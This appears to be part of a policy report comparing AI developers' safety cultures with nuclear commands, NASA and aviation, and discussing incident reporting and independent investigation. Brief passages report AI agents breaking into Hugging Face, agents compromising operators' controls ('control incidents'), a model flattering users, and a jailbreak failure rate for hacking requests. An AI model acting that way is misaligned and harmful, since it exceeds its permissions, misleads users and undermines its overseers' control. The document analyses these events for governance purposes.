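The developers' accounts often leave out who knew about a problem and who objected. It is tempting to fill these gaps with what the archives revealed about nuclear commands, but that relies on an argument from analogy:

1. The nuclear commands had conflicting goals, hidden interactions between their systems, and trouble learning from near misses.
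2. AI developers share the features that caused these problems.
3. AI developers are therefore likely to fail in similar ways.

The archives Sagan used support the first premise well on goals and interactions. The evidence on learning is mixed. President Kennedy ordered coded locks about eighteen months after the idea arose, but officials took almost sixteen years to remove an unsafe missile from alert. All of this evidence comes from one country, the United States.

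The second premise is harder to test because it concerns causes. In the nuclear commands, goal conflict arose because units had their own budgets and reputations to protect, and hidden interactions because nobody understood how all the parts could affect one another. Both conditions clearly exist at AI developers too. The commands learned poorly partly because of secrecy and fear of blame, which also exist at AI companies. But developers get feedback from millions of users, which no nuclear command had.

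The nuclear commands had false alarms, missed warnings and altered evidence, but never an accidental nuclear explosion. So even if both premises are true, the analogy alone is a reason to expect near misses at AI developers, not a catastrophe. Expecting a catastrophe requires a further premise, such as that AI safeguards are less dependable than the devices that keep a dropped bomb inert. This is plausible, since the Pentagon wanted less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident. In tests designed to trick it, OpenAI's Astra failed to refuse 8.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, though other filters may have caught some of them.

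Some of what the analogy predicts has already happened. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Direct evidence like this is better than an analogy, but nuclear history is still useful for suggesting what to look for, such as a safety measure that creates a new danger.

### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and sorts them into four groups: early attempts to control a new technology, international strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Organizations appear mainly in the last group, for which Hatz cites seven works. Those works draw on nuclear power and other regulated industries rather than weapons commands. Hatz does not cite Sagan, Feaver or Perrow.

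The true share may be higher, because Hatz's search would tend to find papers about treaties. Her examples of search terms are "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency), and none of them concerns accidents, safety culture or military command. Still, most researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons have probably been more interested in relations between states than in what happens inside an organization.

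The seven works recommend, among other things, that developers show in advance that their risks stay below a set limit, as nuclear regulators require. Hatz describes this group as "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven methods. The weapons record gives less reason for optimism, because missile crews had strict rules and frequent tests but still found ways around both.

Hatz's main conclusion is that the analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are not very similar. It supplies concepts, helps people avoid policies that failed, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. She is right about these uses, but using the analogy to predict how a company will behave requires the company to resemble a nuclear command in whatever caused the command's behavior.

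### Differences that matter

Most objections to the analogy concern the spread of the technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that the differences outweigh the similarities. Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 while governments built two, and little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly. More than 60 specialists met in Washington in February 2026 to discuss the comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes their view as "informative and incomplete", for similar reasons.

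These are good reasons not to copy the nonproliferation treaty, but they do little to weaken a comparison between organizations. An engineer can be afraid to report a mistake whether the employer runs missiles or trains models. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar, wrote in a paper for the meeting that some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age came from misperception, poor communication and "organizational pathologies". He argued that people working on AI should therefore think about safety culture as well as technical safeguards.

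The comparison is weakest on time pressure. A nuclear command had to be able to respond within minutes, because an attack might destroy its forces. An AI developer mostly sets its own deadlines, and a model released a month late still works. A rival may gain customers in the meantime, but managers can choose to accept that loss.

A developer can also test a model by releasing it to a few customers first, whereas a nuclear command cannot test the safety of its procedures by firing a few missiles. Gradual release works well for finding common faults, such as ChatGPT's flattery, which users noticed within days. It works much less well for rare faults, such as helping someone build a weapon, because the first clear sign might be an attack. A company can withdraw a model that it runs itself, but this cannot undo harm or retrieve stolen weights.

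AI researchers can resign, join a rival company and talk to reporters, while missile officers worked under military discipline and could not move to a competing command. This freedom makes it harder for a company to hide a problem for decades. But when worried researchers leave, fewer people remain who are likely to object to the next release.

Other differences make the comparison more worrying. An AI developer makes money from releases, whereas a nuclear command earned no revenue by launching its missiles. A developer also has to choose between speed and caution every few months, while a command's goals conflicted most sharply during alerts, which were rare.

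Outside control of AI companies is also weaker. Many of the largest improvements in nuclear safety came from civilians who could give the military orders, as Kennedy did when he required coded locks. With AI developers, the US government relies largely on promises, including those in the White House Accord. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that no independent institution would have discovered that summer's hacking incidents if the companies had kept quiet. That is true of institutions, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems and announced it before OpenAI did. Victims can provide this check only when the harm reaches someone outside the company.

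AI companies are young and change quickly, which could make them either more or less safe than nuclear commands. They have few tested procedures, but also fewer bad habits that everyone has stopped noticing. Replacing a model every few months makes lessons go out of date, but it also retires flawed designs sooner than the Air Force retired its unsafe missile.

The evidence on goal conflict applies best to AI developers, because they face such conflict more often than the nuclear commands did. The evidence on hidden interactions also applies. The evidence on learning is the hardest to apply, because developers have better feedback than the commands did but fewer outsiders who can make them act on it.

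### Comparisons with other disasters

Barkett and colleagues compare AI development with three disasters outside nuclear weapons commands: the Challenger launch, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after faulty sensor data led its software to push the nose down. They identify four mechanisms that led to these disasters and find all four in AI development.

| Mechanism | Historical example | Evidence offered about AI |
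|---|---|---|
| Production pressure makes people who urge caution prove the danger | NASA's launch schedule had already slipped several times | Companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China |
| Past success creates false assurance | Each shuttle flight that survived O-ring damage made the next approval easier | Developers treat test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
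| Structural secrecy keeps information from people who need it | Operators at Three Mile Island dealt with anomalies informally and did not report them systematically | Safety researchers left companies, saying that products came first |
| Independent oversight erodes | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's certification work | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety rules |

The evidence about AI is thinner than the historical evidence. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has shifted at AI developers just as it did at NASA. They cite a 2014 book, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 race model, a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, and a 2025 paper on cooperation between developers. The first three appeared too early to describe how today's companies decide on releases. The GPT-4o update would have been better evidence, because OpenAI gave favorable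 numbers more weight than its testers' doubts.

Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry it covered. But the review collected studies that had applied the idea of normalized deviance, so it was likely to find those dynamics.

They acknowledge the limits of their argument. The full record of this kind of drift exists only after a disaster, so they can show that AI development is consistent with it but not that it is happening. Faults in a model are also harder to measure than damage to an O-ring, and AI developers know more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage.

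One proposed test uses the companies' published safety rules. If a company is learning, its rules can be expected to change in response to new safety information, and its thresholds to become more precise or stricter. If it is normalizing deviance, its rules can be expected to become more permissive after competitive events, and clauses about rivals to become more entrenched.

The revisions of 2025 and 2026 fit both patterns. OpenAI and Anthropic gave themselves more room to respond to rivals, while Google DeepMind raised its security standard. The test also cannot distinguish normalization from a deliberate choice. Anthropic argued openly for replacing its commitment to pause, so its leaders knew they were giving something up, whereas people who have normalized a risk no longer notice that they are.

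*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) examines a wider range of disasters and draws six lessons that organizations keep failing to learn. Four overlap with Barkett and colleagues' account: organizations underestimate risk, reward the wrong things, constantly rush and suppress bad news. The other two are that safe parts do not guarantee a safe system, and that organizations shift responsibility to the system's operators.

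A 2018 crash is an example of the last problem. A self-driving Uber car failed to recognize a pedestrian walking her bicycle across the road, and it hit and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch a machine that usually needed no help, a task people do badly. An AI developer could similarly shift responsibility to users by telling them to check everything an agent does.

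Most of the AI evidence in *Unsafe at any AUC* comes from products already in use. In one case, a program estimated patients' medical needs from past spending and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had received less care. This is good evidence that a reasonable-looking measure can hide a serious fault, but little evidence of how frontier developers decide on releases. Kroll and colleagues also reject discussions of AI as a source of catastrophe in itself, so they don't consider some of the dangers that worry developers' own staff. Still, their point that safe parts can form an unsafe system explains the GPT-4o accident better than gradual drift does, because each change to the model had looked beneficial on its own.

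Both papers start from disasters, and Perrow warned that this can make common conditions look like causes. Suppose that 90 percent of organizations with dangerous technology work under heavy schedule pressure, and that this pressure has no effect on disasters. A researcher who picked three disasters would still find pressure in all of them 73 percent of the time (0.9³ = 0.729). If disasters happened only under pressure, the researcher would find it every time. Finding pressure in all three disasters therefore favors the hypothesis that they happen only under pressure by a factor of only about 1.4.

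The cases are still useful. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and say that they show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. But to support their stronger claim, that AI developers are predisposed to drift toward failure, they would need to compare these cases with organizations that had the same conditions and no disaster. Such organizations exist, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points to the kinds that the Berkeley team studied, such as aircraft carriers. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge the underlying difficulty that, while an accident proves a system unsafe, the absence of one does not prove it safe.

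One of Kroll and colleagues' examples, the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, comes closer to a fair comparison. The program checks the quality of work on submarine hulls. According to Kroll and colleagues, the Navy has lost only one ship covered by the program in an accident, the USS *Scorpion*. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to return it to service sooner during the Cold War. The program's record suggests that a military organization can usually put safety ahead of readiness, and that the exceptions are dangerous. But the *Scorpion* is only one loss, and investigators never established for certain why it sank.

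### Safety staff with the power to stop a release

At NASA, safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch. Barkett and colleagues want AI developers to answer every safety objection in writing and to give safety staff a separate line of authority, so that managers who want to release a model cannot overrule them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly gives its safety staff the final say.

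A separate department is not enough. The risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank, and responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. Interest rates rose, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years after the test. Appointing an official critic may not help much either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect because others could tell that the disagreement wasn't genuine.

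Site reliability engineering has worked better at large technology companies. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, called its error budget. A target of 99.9 percent availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If a team uses up its error budget, it has to delay launching new features. Executives can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterward.

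The advance commitment would transfer well to AI safety, because safety staff would not have to win a new argument before every launch. The budget itself would not transfer, because no company can permit a set amount of help with making weapons each month. Executives also have a stronger selfish reason to respect a limit on downtime, which drives away their own customers, than a limit that mainly protects strangers.

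### Protected incident reporting

Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration and keeps the reports confidential. People who report do not face discipline except for gross negligence, according to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025). Such a system directly addresses the fear that kept people in the nuclear commands silent.

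Many writers recommend a version of aviation's confidential reporting system for AI, but they describe the system more than they measure its effects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, uses it to illustrate confidential reporting without estimating how many accidents it has prevented. An estimate would be difficult because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

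An aviation safety report can be useful without identifying anyone, because thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of a strange test result might identify a team of ten people. A reporting system for AI companies would probably need legal protection for people who report, because anonymity would often fail.

Current American plans focus on reports from companies rather than from individuals. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. These count even if they affect nobody outside the company. The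 guidance also covers near misses, and recommends that developers keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

Hoefer sees a conflict between learning from accidents and assigning liability for them. An honest report of what engineers knew, and when, would help other developers prevent the next accident, but it would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements that would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. Aviation's exception for gross negligence would be worth copying too, because without it a reckless company could escape responsibility by reporting first.

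Companies may also be reluctant to share what they learn with rivals. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, countries needed a high degree of trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, because doing so could reveal sensitive information. Companies could reduce this problem by sending reports to a government agency that removes trade secrets before passing on the lessons.

### Independent investigation

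Without an investigation, an incident report contains only what the reporting company knows and chooses to include. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that public databases of AI incidents lack the investigators that aviation has. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the industry and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this separation is essential, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicize them.

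The Hugging Face incident showed that AI has no equivalent. According to GovAI, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) called for stronger rules on sharing information. They later proposed a federal investigator with the power to demand documents and testimony. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

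Members of Congress have proposed parts of such a system. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, includes incident reporting and independent audits, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). In November, DiMolfetta reported on another bill that would create a board to review AI and cybersecurity incidents (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

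Investigation should transfer to AI more easily than audits before release. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI abilities change too quickly for an audit to have a fixed target, and that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. An investigator can instead start from a particular event and ask how it happened, but would still need access to the model and its logs, and the expertise to understand them.

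Aviation also shows that an investigator can do little alone. The FAA approved the 737 MAX even though the United States had both the NTSB and confidential reporting. The NTSB also made recommendations after a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in 2025. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, reports that the board judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. The NTSB cannot force the FAA to adopt its recommendations, but it publishes its judgments so that Congress and the public can see which recommendations the FAA has not met.
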